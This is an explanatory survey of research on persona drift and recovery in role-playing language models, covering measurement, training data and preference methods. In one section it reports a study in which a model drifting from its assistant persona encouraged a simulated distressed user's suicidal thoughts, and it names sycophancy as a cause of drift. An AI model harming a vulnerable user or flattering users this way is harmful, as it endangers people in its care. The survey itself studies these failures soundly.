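# Evaluating persona drift and recovery in role-playing language models

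## What persona drift and recovery are

A role-playing language model speaks as a given character, such as a figure from a novel, a companion in a chat app or a student on whom trainee teachers can practise. Its persona is the character, role or set of traits it should speak and act from. A developer can assign a persona by describing it in a prompt or by role-play fine-tuning, which further trains the model's weights to play one or more characters. Over a long conversation, the model's replies can move away from the assigned persona, which researchers call persona drift. Recovery is the return to that persona.

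In an invented example, a prompt tells a model to play Edda, a short-tempered ferrywoman in a river town who distrusts strangers and knows nothing beyond the next valley. Early on, a user asks what a crossing costs, and the model replies, "Two coppers, and you row if the wind drops." About twenty exchanges later, after a run of practical questions, the user asks what to pack for the journey upriver. The model replies, "Great question! Here are some essentials for your trip", and gives a tidy list. When the user objects that this does not sound like Edda, the model answers, "Salt fish and a dry blanket. What else would you need?" Three questions later, it is writing tidy lists again.

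Persona drift is a change away from the intended persona over a conversation, when neither the persona nor the story calls for it. The slide into tidy lists is drift, and it is also reversion, because the model returns to the default assistant persona, the helpful-assistant character that general post-training gives a chat model. If Edda instead turned into a kindly innkeeper or picked up the user's manner of speaking, that would be drift without reversion. Her curt answer about salt fish is recovery, a return towards the reference behaviour after drift, and the model relapses when the lists come back. Recovery can come unaided or after a correction. Here the user complained, but an operator could instead insert a corrective prompt, which is text meant to bring the model back to its persona. The bluntest kind, persona re-injection, repeats the whole persona description.

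Testers need to define "reference behaviour" before they can measure drift or recovery. They can compare a late reply with the model's first answers, with the character profile, or with the same model playing no character. If Edda's first replies were already milder than her description, a return to that mildness is full recovery measured against her first answers but only partial recovery measured against the profile.

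A shortfall that is present from the first reply and never grows, such as a character being too timid throughout, is a fidelity problem rather than drift. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *ANIMASK*, had six models play the characters of forty stories and interviewed each character at five points. A judge model graded the answers against the character's profile. Average scores were between 87 and 96 out of 100, and the median drift was zero for all six models. Yet the stories came out flatter and cooler than their authors' continuations, and only seven of 240 replays ended with a goal achieved, which Zhang and colleagues trace to the cautious defaults of the underlying models. The result also counts against the idea that drift is universal, though interviews may overstate how well a model stays in character. Leins, Haase and colleagues (2026), in *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, cite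 earlier work in which models kept giving in-character answers to direct questions while the persona faded from their spontaneous behaviour.

### Where a persona resides

Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Personas?*, write one round of a role-play conversation as

$$r_t = f_\theta(p, h_{t-1}, u_t)$$

Here $r_t$ is the model's reply in round $t$, $u_t$ is the user's latest message, $h_{t-1}$ is the history of all earlier messages and replies, $p$ is the system prompt (text that the operator places before the conversation) and $\theta$ stands for the model's weights. A persona can be stored in any of $p$, $h_{t-1}$ and $\theta$. The system prompt contains Edda's description, and the history contains her earlier replies, which serve as examples of how she talks. Role-play fine-tuning stores a persona in the weights.

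*The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (Fraile Navarro, 2026) examines the separate effects of the system prompt and the conversation history on a persona. The study followed an accident in which Paul, a personal agent running on Claude Opus 4.5, answered an ordinary greeting as if Paul were somebody else. The software had supplied the persona description only at the start of a session, so every resumed turn had the history but not the description. Fraile Navarro then recreated both conditions. Failures such as speaking of Paul as a third party occurred in none of 20 sessions with the description present on every turn, and in 37 of 40 without it. The history could still sustain the persona for a while. When the description was removed after a human conversation rich in Paul's character, the agent kept his identity in all 20 sessions. When a single automated status check replaced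 that conversation, the agent failed in all ten sessions. These results come from one model in one agent set-up, so the proportions may not hold elsewhere.

The agent fell back to "Claude", the default assistant persona, which is stored in the weights. Understanding AI's *The many masks LLMs wear* explains how such a character gets there. A base model, trained on internet text, has no default personality and continues any text it receives in the style of its author. Developers then train it on sample chats and on human rankings of its answers until it plays one character nearly all the time, typically a friendly and mild-mannered assistant. Edda's description therefore competes with a character already in the weights. Luz de Araujo and colleagues saw the result in dialogues of more than 100 rounds, where in-persona answers grew steadily more like those the same model gave with $p$ left empty.

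### Three cases that share the name

Edda and Paul are cases of an assigned character fading. Researchers also use "persona drift" for shifts in the default assistant persona. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) had simulated users talk for up to 15 turns with three open-weight models that had no assigned character. They measured drift along a direction in the models' activations that separates the assistant from other characters. They found that coding and writing help kept the models close to the assistant, while therapy-like conversations and philosophical conversations about AI moved them away from it. In one conversation with a simulated user in distress, a model eventually encouraged suicidal thoughts.

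Lu and colleagues' models drift away from the assistant, whereas Edda drifts towards it, so a remedy for one may harm the other. Lu and colleagues could make models less likely to act on harmful personas by pushing their activations towards the assistant end, but the same push would presumably make Edda start writing tidy lists sooner.

The remaining case is a simulated human who loses assigned traits. Leins and colleagues had models play a student with ADHD who tells a friend about the school day over 28 turns, and had four judge models rate the student's symptoms on a clinical scale after every four turns. The persona is assigned, as Edda's is, but the scale was made for assessing real people. A casual reader may not notice the drift, because the student can keep the same school day and the same complaints about homework while the inattention fades. This ruins the data for a researcher.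 A usability test, for example, is meaningless if a simulated beginner starts answering like an expert. Leins and colleagues left out students with mild or no symptoms because these had shown negligible drift, as one would expect if personas drift towards the model's default.

Papers do not always distinguish drift from the persona a provider specified from drift from instructions in a prompt. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (Ko and Geiping, 2026) defines persona drift as a gradual move away from the personality that the provider specified. But the first evidence it cites is *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024), in which models departed from instructions in a prompt, such as an order to reply in French. A drift result is hard to interpret without knowing which persona the model was supposed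 to keep.

### Change that the story warrants

Characters also change for good reasons. If the ferrywoman Edda turns quiet and lets strangers cross for free after her brother drowns, a comparison with her first replies will show a large change, but none of it is drift. It would be a worse portrayal if she kept haggling over coppers the morning after his death.

*ArcANE* (Song, Kim and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark built around this point. It tests a character with the same question at several stages of a novel, and the right answer changes with the stage. When a former bully asks Harry Potter for help, an early Harry should refuse, a later one should hesitate and a still later one should accept. Song, Kim and colleagues found that most existing benchmarks treat the character as unchanging, so they would lower Edda's score for grieving.

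Some character changes need more evidence than others. In *PHASE-Tree* (2026), one decisive scene can end a relationship, but a shift in core personality needs evidence from many episodes. The paper's example is Chandler Bing, from the television series *Friends*, whose avoidance of commitment gives way to marital responsibility over several seasons. The method updates a trait only when the change shows in more than one episode, some of the events behind it are important, and enough episodes have passed since the last update to that trait.

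*Beyond Borrowed Histories* (2026) addresses this problem with two scoring scales. One covers the stability of identity, personality, values and role. The other covers emotional development, and gives its lowest mark to emotions that reverse, escalate or disappear abruptly without events that justify them. Grief after a drowning is acceptable on both scales, but grief after a question about packing fails on the emotional one. The Harry Potter example is in some tension with the top mark for stability, which requires values to hold throughout, but that mark applies to a single session and Harry changes over several books. Raters need to see the events between the profile and the reply to tell drift from development.

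### The early evidence

Li and colleagues designed one of the early tests. They had two copies of a model talk for eight rounds, each under its own system prompt, with one playing the user and the other as the agent under test. They then went back through the conversation and, at each round, replaced the user's message with a probe, a fixed question that shows whether the agent still follows its prompt. For the agent told to reply in French, the probe was a question about what to do in London as a tourist, and a language detector scored the reply. Each of the 100 system prompts had its own scoring function, a few lines of code that return a number between 0 and 1, so no human or model had to judge the replies.

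Across 200 conversations of eight rounds each, LLaMA2-chat-70B gradually stopped following its own prompt, and the decline was significant within those eight rounds. More surprisingly, it began to follow its partner's prompt. GPT-3.5 was more stable but still lost about 10% of its stability. It is less clear how far these results apply to characters, because only one of the five categories of prompt concerned the agent's character, while the others covered things like answer formats and languages. Luz de Araujo and colleagues also object that when two models talk to each other, the effect of a long dialogue is mixed with the effect of the partner.

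Choi, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Examining Identity Drift in Conversations of LLM Agents*, studied something closer to personality. They had pairs of agents discuss 36 personal themes taken from a psychology experiment on closeness, and gave the agents fourteen questionnaires after the 12th, 24th and 36th themes. They then counted how many of the 40 subscales showed no statistically significant change. In the LLaMA 3.1 family, the count was 23 for the 8-billion-parameter model, 6 for the 70-billion model and 7 for the 405-billion model. They conclude that larger models drift more.

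That conclusion concerns the default behaviour of the nine models compared, which had no persona to keep, although it has since circulated as a finding about personas. The small models also tended to deflect personal themes by saying they were AI systems, which left them little identity to lose. The large models invented memories and feelings, which then became part of the conversation and may have shaped later answers.

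Only GPT-4o and LLaMA 3.1 405B were then given personas. GPT-4o kept 5 subscales steady without a persona, 2 with outgoing, goal-oriented personas, and 6 with emotionally sensitive ones. LLaMA kept 7 steady without a persona, 16 with the outgoing personas, and 10 with the sensitive ones. Personas therefore seem to have steadied LLaMA and done little for GPT-4o, though each persona condition had half as many conversations as the comparison without personas, which makes a real change harder to detect.

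### The attention-decay account

Li and colleagues also proposed a cause. A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. To choose the next token, each of its attention heads spreads a set of weights over all the tokens so far, and the weights sum to 1. Write $\alpha_{t,i}$ for the weight that token $i$ receives at step $t$, and $|s|$ for the number of tokens in the system prompt. The prompt's share of the attention is then

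$$\pi(t) = \sum_{i=1}^{|s|} \alpha_{t,i}$$

As the conversation grows, the model divides the same total attention among more tokens, so the prompt gets a smaller share and has less influence on the next token. The replies then follow the prompt less closely, and Edda's temper fades from them.

They tracked the share of attention on the prompt in LLaMA2-7B, a smaller relative of the model in their drift test, and found that it did decay. Unexpectedly, the share stayed almost level while the model wrote a single reply and dropped sharply from one turn to the next. If attention spread evenly over a longer text, the share would shrink smoothly with every token, whoever wrote it. They give a geometric explanation, which they prove for a simplified transformer. The model's own tokens stay within the narrow range of directions that the prompt's tokens occupy, so they dilute the prompt very little.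 The user's tokens can come from outside that range and widen it, which makes the prompt a smaller part of the whole.

The weak step in this explanation is the claim that reduced attention to the prompt causes drift. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their measurements show only that the two occur together, and they call the causal link a hypothesis. They tested it indirectly with a method that replaces the share $\pi$ by $\pi^k$ for some $k$ between 0 and 1 (at $k = 0.5$, a share of 0.25 becomes 0.5). The agent followed its prompt better but was somewhat less accurate on a test of general knowledge. This fits the hypothesis, but extra attention to an instruction could strengthen obedience even if something else had weakened it.

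Fading attention to a system prompt also cannot explain every case. The models Lu and colleagues studied drifted without a system prompt, and their position depended mostly on the user's latest message. Leins and colleagues list other possible causes, including sycophancy. Training rewards agreeable and socially expected answers, which may draw a model away from any persona that, like Edda, is neither agreeable nor conventional. Attention decay plausibly contributes to the fading of prompted characters, but none of these studies has shown that it is the cause.

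### From a published score to turn 50

Evaluations of role-play models usually report two scores. Role-playing accuracy is the share of test items on which the model gives the answer marked correct for its character. Character fidelity is a rating of how well the responses match the character's knowledge, style, personality and values. The rating often comes from an LLM judge, a language model that scores another model's responses against a written rubric. Luz de Araujo and colleagues found that evaluations of models with personas overwhelmingly consist of one query and one reply, so the conversation history, which they write as $h$, is empty.

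At turn 50, the model's context holds 49 rounds of the user's messages and the model's own replies, including any replies the user has corrected. Fraile Navarro asked 18 agents that had returned to normal conversation after a user's correction who was speaking. Only one still answered as Paul, according to a coding scheme revised after the raters had disagreed, while all 17 agents that had kept their persona description answered as Paul. What can one conclude from a role-play model's published scores about its fiftieth reply, or about its reply after a user says "that does not sound like Edda"?

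## How role-play models are trained on example dialogues

A role-play model's behavior at turn 50 of a conversation depends partly on the dialogues it was trained on. Most developers first collect a profile of the character, then produce dialogues or scenes from it, filter out the bad ones, put the rest into a fixed format, and finally train the model to predict the character's lines. *RoleLLM* (Wang, Peng and colleagues, 2023) documents each step, so its method is a convenient example.

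The researchers chose 100 characters, 95 English and 5 Chinese, from film and television scripts. Each character's profile combined dialogue from the scripts with a description and catchphrases that GPT-4 wrote and the researchers checked. To teach speaking style, they prompted GPT-4 to act as the character, gave it the five most relevant exchanges from the script, and had it answer general requests, the kind people send to an assistant. To teach knowledge, they had GPT-3.5 generate questions and answers from each piece of the profile, with a confidence score for each pair so that they could discard doubtful ones.

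They then removed duplicates, unfinished answers, refusals and answers that revealed the character was played by an AI. This left 168,093 items, about 88% of them general requests. Experts judged that, in a random sample of these, 77% of the responses fully captured the character's style, personality and knowledge, so a sizeable minority of the training responses were probably a little out of character.

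Each training example contains a system instruction, a request and a response. In one, the character is Dr. Hannibal Lecter, the cultured murderer of *The Silence of the Lambs*. The system instruction gives his name, description and catchphrases and tells the model to speak like him. The request is to find the length of a list containing an apple, a banana and a cherry. The response begins "Three, my dear", names the fruits and calls them "Quite the charming little selection". A developer can also shorten the system instruction to little more than a name, but the model then has to store more of the persona in its weights.

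The last step is supervised fine-tuning. Wang and colleagues trained LLaMA-7B, a base model, on the English items. Training adjusts the weights $\theta$ so that the model gives a higher probability to each token of the character's replies. If $p$ is the system prompt, $h_{t-1}$ the history, $u_t$ the user's message and $r_{t,j}$ the $j$-th token of the character's reply in round $t$, training reduces the loss

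$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{j=1}^{|r_t|}\log P_\theta\left(r_{t,j}\mid p,\,h_{t-1},\,u_t,\,r_{t,<j}\right)$$

where $T$ is the number of rounds in the dialogue and $r_{t,<j}$ stands for the earlier tokens of the same reply. Suppose the training data contain the ferrywoman Edda's line "Two coppers, and you row if the wind drops." If the model has read "Two" and gives "coppers" a probability of 0.5, that token adds about 0.69 to the loss. At a probability of 0.01 it adds about 4.6. The user's messages appear only behind the bar, as context, so the model reads them without learning to write them. Wang and colleagues' items have a single round, so for them $T = 1$.

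During training, the history $h_{t-1}$ comes from the training data, so the earlier replies in it are nearly always in character. In a real conversation, the history contains the model's own replies, including any tidy lists, and the model has not been trained on how Edda would continue after those. Drift would probably compound, with a first slip making the next more likely, because the model has learned to match the style of the history. This is an inference from the form of the loss, and a capable model might still recover.

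### Teaching a character what it should not know

Shao, Li and colleagues (2023) tried in *Character-LLM* to train characters on experiences instead of descriptions. They started from the Wikipedia pages of nine figures, including Beethoven, Cleopatra and Hermione Granger. GPT-3.5 was given a passage about one period of a figure's life, proposed scenes that could plausibly have happened then, and expanded each into a script. Beethoven's scenes include lessons with his harsh father. The scripts contain everyone's speech but only the main character's thoughts. Each character got about 1,600 scenes, with an average of 13.2 turns per scene and 36 words per turn.

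Shao and colleagues trained a separate copy of LLaMA 7B on each character's scenes, going through the data ten times. They let each copy over-fit, or learn the training scenes too closely to predict unseen ones well, because over-fit models had given better replies in early trials. Training each copy took about an hour on eight GPUs.

The base model's training data also included much that Beethoven could not have known, and the model would readily use it. Shao and colleagues therefore added fewer than 100 "protective" scenes per character, in which someone keeps asking about things the character cannot know and the character reacts with confusion. In their example, a Beethoven model trained without these scenes answered a request for a sorting algorithm in Python, while one trained with them asked what the words meant. They also report that models trained on protective scenes showed the same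 confusion when given provoking questions that were not in the training scenes.

The protective scenes and the RoleLLM data, from which Wang and colleagues had removed refusals, train opposite reactions. Beethoven is baffled by code in the protective scenes, while Lecter counts fruit when asked in the RoleLLM data. The same character may need both reactions. Edda should answer a question about packing in her own curt way, but she should not understand Python. Cases between these are harder, such as a question about a town two valleys away, and a model trained on only one kind of example has little basis for choosing the right reaction.

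Both projects relied on a stronger model to write the training data. Lu, Yu and colleagues (2024) avoided this in *Large Language Models are Superpositions of All Characters* with a method called Ditto. They argue that a language model has already been trained on text about thousands of characters and how they talk, so it can write its own examples. They collected 3,902 characters with English and Chinese profiles from Wikidata and Wikipedia, and used four sizes of Qwen-Chat, from 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. Each model generated its own training set and was then trained on it.

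For every character, Lu, Yu and colleagues gave the model that character's profile and another's, and had it write questions that only one of the two could answer. For Alice from *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*, it wrote one question about the Cheshire Cat and another about the cartoon *Family Guy*. The model then answered as the character, using the full profile. Before fine-tuning, the researchers replaced the profile with a one-line introduction such as "You are Edward III of England, king of England." The model then had to give the same answers using what it had learned in its original training.

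This method depends on the character appearing in the model's training data. Edda has no Wikipedia page, so a model given only a one-line introduction would have to invent most of her. In *PsyMem*, Cheng, Qin and colleagues (2025) say that methods relying on a model's internal knowledge work for famous characters but fail for obscure ones. Lu, Yu and colleagues trained models on data written by weaker or stronger models. The trained models could learn a steady role identity even from a weaker teacher, but their own internal knowledge limited how much they could supply about the character. If this holds generally, a model could keep a character's voice throughout a conversation while getting facts about the character wrong, and a test of voice alone would miss those errors.

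### Novels, synthetic people and story time

More recent projects have looked for better training material. CoSER (2025) takes dialogues and inner thoughts from novels instead of asking a model to invent them. Cheng and colleagues count 17,966 characters and 29,798 conversations averaging 13.2 turns in its data, and use a 70-billion-parameter CoSER model as one of their baselines. Novelists' dialogue is attractive to anyone worried about reversion because it has none of the chat-assistant habits that may appear in lines GPT-4 writes for a character like Hannibal Lecter. Training on novels therefore removes one plausible source of drift, though this doesn't prove that it reduces drift.

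Cheng and colleagues also used novels, extracting 38,962 dialogues by 5,414 characters from 539 of them. They object that earlier profiles, with text such as "introverted and loyal", do not specify how introverted a character is. PsyMem adds 26 numerical indicators to a short text description, covering the Big Five personality traits, ten basic values, six aspects of social behaviour and leadership, and ways of handling conflict. Edda might score 1 out of 5 for agreeableness and 4 for valuing security.

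The other addition is memory. Cheng and colleagues turned each novel into a graph of characters, events and relationships, from which a program retrieves whatever is relevant to the current exchange. During training, the model receives the retrieved memories alongside the profile and the history, and learns to use them in its reply. Some memories are deliberately irrelevant, so that the model learns to ignore them. Without this stage, the version built on Llama 3.1 answered memory questions less accurately, scoring 44 instead of 90.

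Training took place in two stages, on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama3.1-8B-Instruct. In the first stage, the models learned from profiles and dialogues without memories. In the second, Cheng and colleagues minimised a weighted sum of two losses,

$$\alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{RP}}(\theta) + \mathcal{L}_{\text{RB}}(\theta), \qquad \alpha = 20$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{RP}}$ is the loss on the novel dialogues with memories and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{RB}}$ is the loss on general conversations.

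The training data includes general conversations because a model trained only on characters tends to lose other abilities. But ordinary assistant conversations would also reinforce the default assistant persona, which Edda reverts to. Cheng and colleagues therefore gave the speakers in the general conversations psychological profiles, so that a character answers even everyday questions. Both models then scored slightly higher on character fidelity than with the unaltered conversations. The benefit peaked at 1,500 of these conversations and was smaller at 3,000, which Cheng and colleagues suspect was because GPT-written text had begun to dominate. They did not measure drift, but the result is consistent with the idea that assistant-like text in the training data weakens a model's portrayal of its character.

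Training data from novels covers only the characters novelists have written about. OpenCharacter (2025) instead uses large-scale synthetic personas to train models to play customisable characters. Lu, Li and colleagues (2025) take a similar approach in *RoleMRC*. They had GPT-4o expand about 10,500 one-sentence descriptions of people, such as a local business owner interested in economic trends, into seven-part profiles that include a speech style, a past, sample lines and an explicit statement of what the person does not know. They kept 10,200 profiles after checks and used them to build 37,900 training items. GPT-4o wrote both sides of the longer chats. For the other items, the researchers took passages and questions from MS MARCO, an existing reading-comprehension dataset, and GPT-4o put the replies into the character's style. The questions may be inside or outside the character's knowledge.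 The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on these items mixed with other role-play data and general instructions.

Edda would fit easily into such a dataset. But one model wrote or restyled every character's replies, so the 10,200 characters may sound less varied than their profiles suggest. A model trained on them could then drift from Edda toward an average synthetic character, and researchers who look only for reversion to the assistant would not notice.

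*Living the Novel* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, December 2025) presents a system designed to let readers chat with a character partway through a novel without learning how it ends. The system extracts a profile of each main character from the novel, including how the character's motives change, and a graph in which every fact has a date in story time. When the reader picks a point in the plot, the system discards all later facts before the character replies. Huang and colleagues evaluated it mainly with four characters from *Twenty Thousand Leagues Under the Sea*.

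Huang and colleagues train their models, based on Qwen-2.5-7B, on prompts that each come with a good and a bad reply. The prompts come from different points in the plot and vary in tone and purpose, so Captain Nemo has to answer a sarcastic visitor as well as a calm one. A second batch adds questions about the plot, questions about future events and attempts to make the character break role, such as a request for Python code. When the question is about the future, Nemo says in his own voice that he doesn't know in the good reply, and answers correctly in the bad one. Huang and colleagues do not report the number of prompts. Their models are rewarded for resembling the good reply more than the bad one, whereas the other models in this section are trained with next-token loss on dialogues.

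The dated facts tie changes in a character to points in the plot, which most role-play data do not do. If Edda's brother drowns in chapter nine, a profile of the whole book will mix her behaviour before and after his death. Training on that mixture could make her grief come and go for no reason in the story, which would look like drift. With dated facts, a tester can check whether her behaviour changes at the right point in the plot.

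### One model per character or one for many

Shao and colleagues trained a separate model for each character because knowledge could otherwise leak between them, so that Hermione might know about Caesar's campaigns. They report that this made role-playing more accurate in preliminary experiments. Huang and colleagues get much of the same benefit with fewer resources by keeping one copy of the base model and training a small set of extra weights, called a LoRA adapter, for each character. The server loads the adapter for the character the user is talking to.

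A model for many characters, such as RoleLLM, Ditto, PsyMem or the RoleMRC models, learns a more general skill, with the aim of playing a new character from a description. An app whose users invent their own characters practically needs this, since it could hardly train a model for each one.

A related choice is whether to store a persona in the weights or in the prompt, but the two choices do not always go together. Shao and colleagues' prompt gives the character's name, the place and the situation, while the life story is in the weights. Ditto serves thousands of characters but still stores most of its information about each one in the weights. RoleLLM puts the description and catchphrases in the prompt, and PsyMem adds numerical indicators and retrieved memories.

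No one has run a controlled comparison of drift in these designs, so what follows is inference. A persona trained into the weights should suffer less when the prompt is missing or loses influence, since less of the persona depends on it. If the personal agent Paul in Fraile Navarro's study had been a model trained only on Paul, it would probably have kept his identity when the software left out the description. In a model trained to play many characters, the weights hold the general skill of role-play, and the prompt still determines which character the model plays. If attention to the prompt fades over a conversation, such a model could keep playing a character but resemble Edda less and less.

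PsyMem might be an exception, because it retrieves character-specific memories for each exchange, and these could work as a regular reminder. But the memories contain facts about the character's life, while Edda's drift was in her manner. Retrieving her brother's name, Tam, would do little to stop the tidy lists.

The starting model probably matters too. Wang and colleagues and Shao and colleagues began with base LLaMA models, which had no default assistant persona from post-training. Lu, Yu and colleagues and Cheng and colleagues began with models already trained as assistants. One would expect those models to revert to the assistant persona more often, while a character built on a base model would drift somewhere else, for instance towards a character who knows everything on the internet. However, GPT models wrote much of the training data in both base-model projects, so those characters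 are not entirely free of assistant influence.

Storing a persona in the weights also makes it harder to change. When the persona is in a prompt, a developer can add the death of Edda's brother in one sentence. A model trained on a thousand cheerful scenes between the two might keep mentioning him as if he were alive, and a tester would have to decide whether to call that drift. For this reason, it seems sensible to store the voice in the adapter and put facts tied to particular dates in the prompt, as Huang and colleagues do.

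### Long dialogues, disturbances and returns

Published turn counts can be hard to compare because some papers count each message as a turn and others count each exchange of two messages. Lu, Li and colleagues count RoleLLM's single question and answer as one turn in their comparison of datasets, while Cheng and colleagues count it as two in theirs. Cheng and colleagues report 536,636 utterances in 38,962 dialogues, or 13.8 per dialogue, so their average of 13.8 turns means about seven rounds between two speakers.

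| Design | Characters | Training data | Average turns | Starting model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Character-LLM, Shao and colleagues | 9 | about 1,600 scenes per character | 13.2 | LLaMA 7B, one per character |
| RoleLLM, Wang and colleagues | 100 | 168,093 items | one question and answer | LLaMA-7B; ChatGLM2-6B for Chinese |
| Ditto, as Cheng and colleagues count it | about 4,000 | 7,186 dialogues | 5.1 | Qwen-Chat, 1.8B to 72B |
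| CoSER, as Cheng and colleagues count it | 17,966 | 29,798 conversations | 13.2 | not listed (one model has 70B parameters) |
| PsyMem, Cheng and colleagues | 5,414 | 38,962 dialogues | 13.8 | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct; Llama3.1-8B-Instruct |
| RoleMRC, Lu, Li and colleagues | 10,200 | 37,900 items | 3.5 overall, 9.5 in free chats | Llama-3.1-8B; Qwen2.5-7B |
| Living the Novel, Huang and colleagues | 4 in the main evaluation | prompts with a good and a bad reply | not reported | Qwen-2.5-7B, one adapter per character |

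None of these averages comes near 50 rounds. Such a conversation would not have fit in the 2,048-token context window of Shao and colleagues' models, since 50 rounds at 36 words a message come to about 3,600 words. Dialogues collected elsewhere are only somewhat longer. For the benchmark in *CHARACTERBENCH*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2024) collected a corpus in which dialogues between human role-players averaged 16.3 turns, dialogues between two models 19.0, and extracts from literature only 3.2. A model can do things at turn 50 that it never practised, but to keep Edda in character that late, it must generalise from much shorter conversations.

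Disturbances are easier to find. The protective scenes are full of them, and characters in Ditto's data have to turn down questions from outside their world. Cheng and colleagues had GPT-4o write 800 questions and refusals for 100 characters and worked them into dialogues from the novels, so the interruptions come in the middle of a story. Nearly all of these disturbances concern what a character knows. Edda's manner, however, began to slip when she was asked practical questions that she could easily answer. Of the datasets in the table, RoleLLM's comes closest to giving a model practice at keeping a character's manner, because Lecter has to stay in character while counting fruit, though only for a single reply with no earlier conversation.

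In some RoleMRC items, the character declines to answer and the user insists. If the passage does not contain the answer, the character is supposed to keep refusing, but if the question is only outside the character's knowledge, the character in the training reply gives in and tries to answer. Customers may want this from a chatbot, but it would train a model playing Edda, who knows nothing beyond the next valley, to abandon part of her persona when the user insists.

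The training dialogues do not show characters returning to role after drifting. Shao and colleagues instruct the scriptwriting model to end protective scenes when the provocation ends, before normal conversation resumes, and the character should stay in role throughout these scenes. Huang and colleagues include drifted replies, but only as the bad half of a pair, so their model learns to prefer the other reply and never has to continue after the bad one. Characters in novels may lie or wear disguises, but they do not turn into an assistant and then apologise. Edda's recovery after the user's complaint probably depends on the base model's general ability to take correction, which may be why the correction does not last.

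Such examples would not be hard to write. A developer could put Edda's tidy list into the history, add the user's objection, and compute the loss only on her answer about salt fish and several replies after it. The mistake would be in the model's context, but the model would not be trained to make it, and it would get some practice at staying in character after recovering.

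## How preferences and rewards are used to keep a model in character

Supervised fine-tuning gives a model examples of what the ferrywoman Edda would say, but no examples of replies to avoid. Making her lines more probable makes other replies less probable overall, but the loss does not specifically penalise out-of-character replies such as tidy lists. If a chat model strongly favoured such lists before training, they may still be almost as probable as her lines afterwards, and a run of practical questions could make them the most probable reply again.

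Developers can penalise the list in two ways. In preference training, the model learns to favour a good reply over a bad one, as with Captain Nemo's paired replies in *Living the Novel*. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own replies and a scoring rule gives each one a reward. Training then makes high-scoring replies more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. Because the model is trained on its own replies, reinforcement learning can correct mistakes that nobody thought to put in a dataset.

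A common form of preference training is direct preference optimisation (DPO). If $x$ is the conversation so far, $y_w$ the preferred reply and $y_l$ the rejected one, DPO minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy from before training, $\beta$ is a constant and $\sigma$ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. At the start, both fractions equal 1 and the loss is about 0.69. Suppose training makes "Salt fish and a dry blanket" ten times more probable and the tidy list ten times less probable. With $\beta = 0.1$, the loss falls to about 0.49, and nearly half of that fall comes from the list becoming less probable.

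### Checking a reply against every line of the profile

Someone or something has to decide which reply is better. Peng and Shang (2024), in *Quantifying and Optimizing Global Faithfulness in Persona-driven Role-playing*, made an early attempt to do this with a formula. Their active-passive-constraint (APC) score splits the profile into single statements and checks the reply against each one. A statement that is relevant to the user's question is active, and the reply should follow from it. An irrelevant statement is passive, and the reply only has to avoid contradicting it. For a question $q$, a reply $r$ and a profile $S$ of statements $s_i$, the score is

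$$V(q,r\mid S)=\sum_{i=1}^{|S|}\Big[P_g(s_i,q)\,P_h(s_i\models r\mid q)+\big(1-P_g(s_i,q)\big)\,P_h(s_i\not\models\neg r\mid q)\Big]$$

Here $P_g$ is the probability that the statement is relevant. One $P_h$ term is the probability that the reply follows from the statement, and the other is the probability that the reply does not contradict it.

A bland reply does well on this score because it contradicts nothing. Peng and Shang therefore subtract the score of a reply that is neutral to every statement, $\sum_i (1-P_g(s_i,q))$, and call the result ΔAPC. Suppose Edda's profile states that she charges two coppers, distrusts strangers and knows nothing beyond the next valley. If a user asks the fare, only the first statement is relevant. Assuming all the probabilities are 0 or 1, "Two coppers" scores 3 and a neutral reply scores 2, so Edda's ΔAPC is 1. If she adds directions to the capital,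 she contradicts the third statement and her ΔAPC drops to 0.

Peng and Shang trained small classifiers on GPT-4's labels to estimate these probabilities. They then sampled replies from a role-playing model, used the score to choose the preferred ones, and applied DPO. For each statement in the profile, the loss favours replies that follow from the statement, weighted by how relevant it is, and replies that don't contradict it, weighted by how irrelevant it is. A separate scorer for each character supplied the preferences, so the model did not train against the scorer that later evaluated it.

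Their results also show how imitation can go wrong. They tested a version of Shao and colleagues' training on invented experiences, in which each training dialogue fits one statement of the profile but may contradict others. On six famous figures with 77 to 599 statements each, a Gemma 7B model trained this way averaged −0.7 on ΔAPC, while the same model without the training, given only the character's name, averaged 3.5. DPO raised the trained model's average to 0.2. For a version that retrieves relevant statements for each question, DPO raised the average from 5.7 to 6.9, although that version got slightly worse at playing Spartacus and Cleopatra. On three invented characters, human raters scored every method 0.4 to 1.6 points higher after DPO on a ten-point scale.

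All of these tests used single questions. The score would also probably miss much of Edda's drift. If no statement in her profile is relevant to packing, the tidy list and the salt fish reply both get a ΔAPC of about 0. Their scores differ only if a classifier labels the cheerful list as contradicting "short-tempered". This is possible, since Peng and Shang show a reply that contradicts a character's introversion, but a slight softening of temper is harder to detect than a wrong fact.

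### Training the reasoning before the reply

Reasoning models write out their thinking before they answer, and this can pull them out of character. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) describe two problems in *Thinking in Character*. The reasoning focuses on the task and neglects the role, and its style is formal where the character's would be vivid. They call the second problem "style drift", but they mean an unsuitable style of reasoning, not a change over a conversation.

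Role-Aware Reasoning trains a model in two stages. In the first, a large reasoning model answers prompts from the RoleLLM data, with instructions to keep the character's emotions, experience, standpoint and motivation in view, and Llama-3-8B learns to imitate its reasoning and replies. In the second, the large model reasons about analytical and vivid scenes, each in both a factual and a character-centred style, and preference training favours the style that suits the scene. Edda, for example, should reason factually when she works out change from a silver coin and in character when she remembers her brother.

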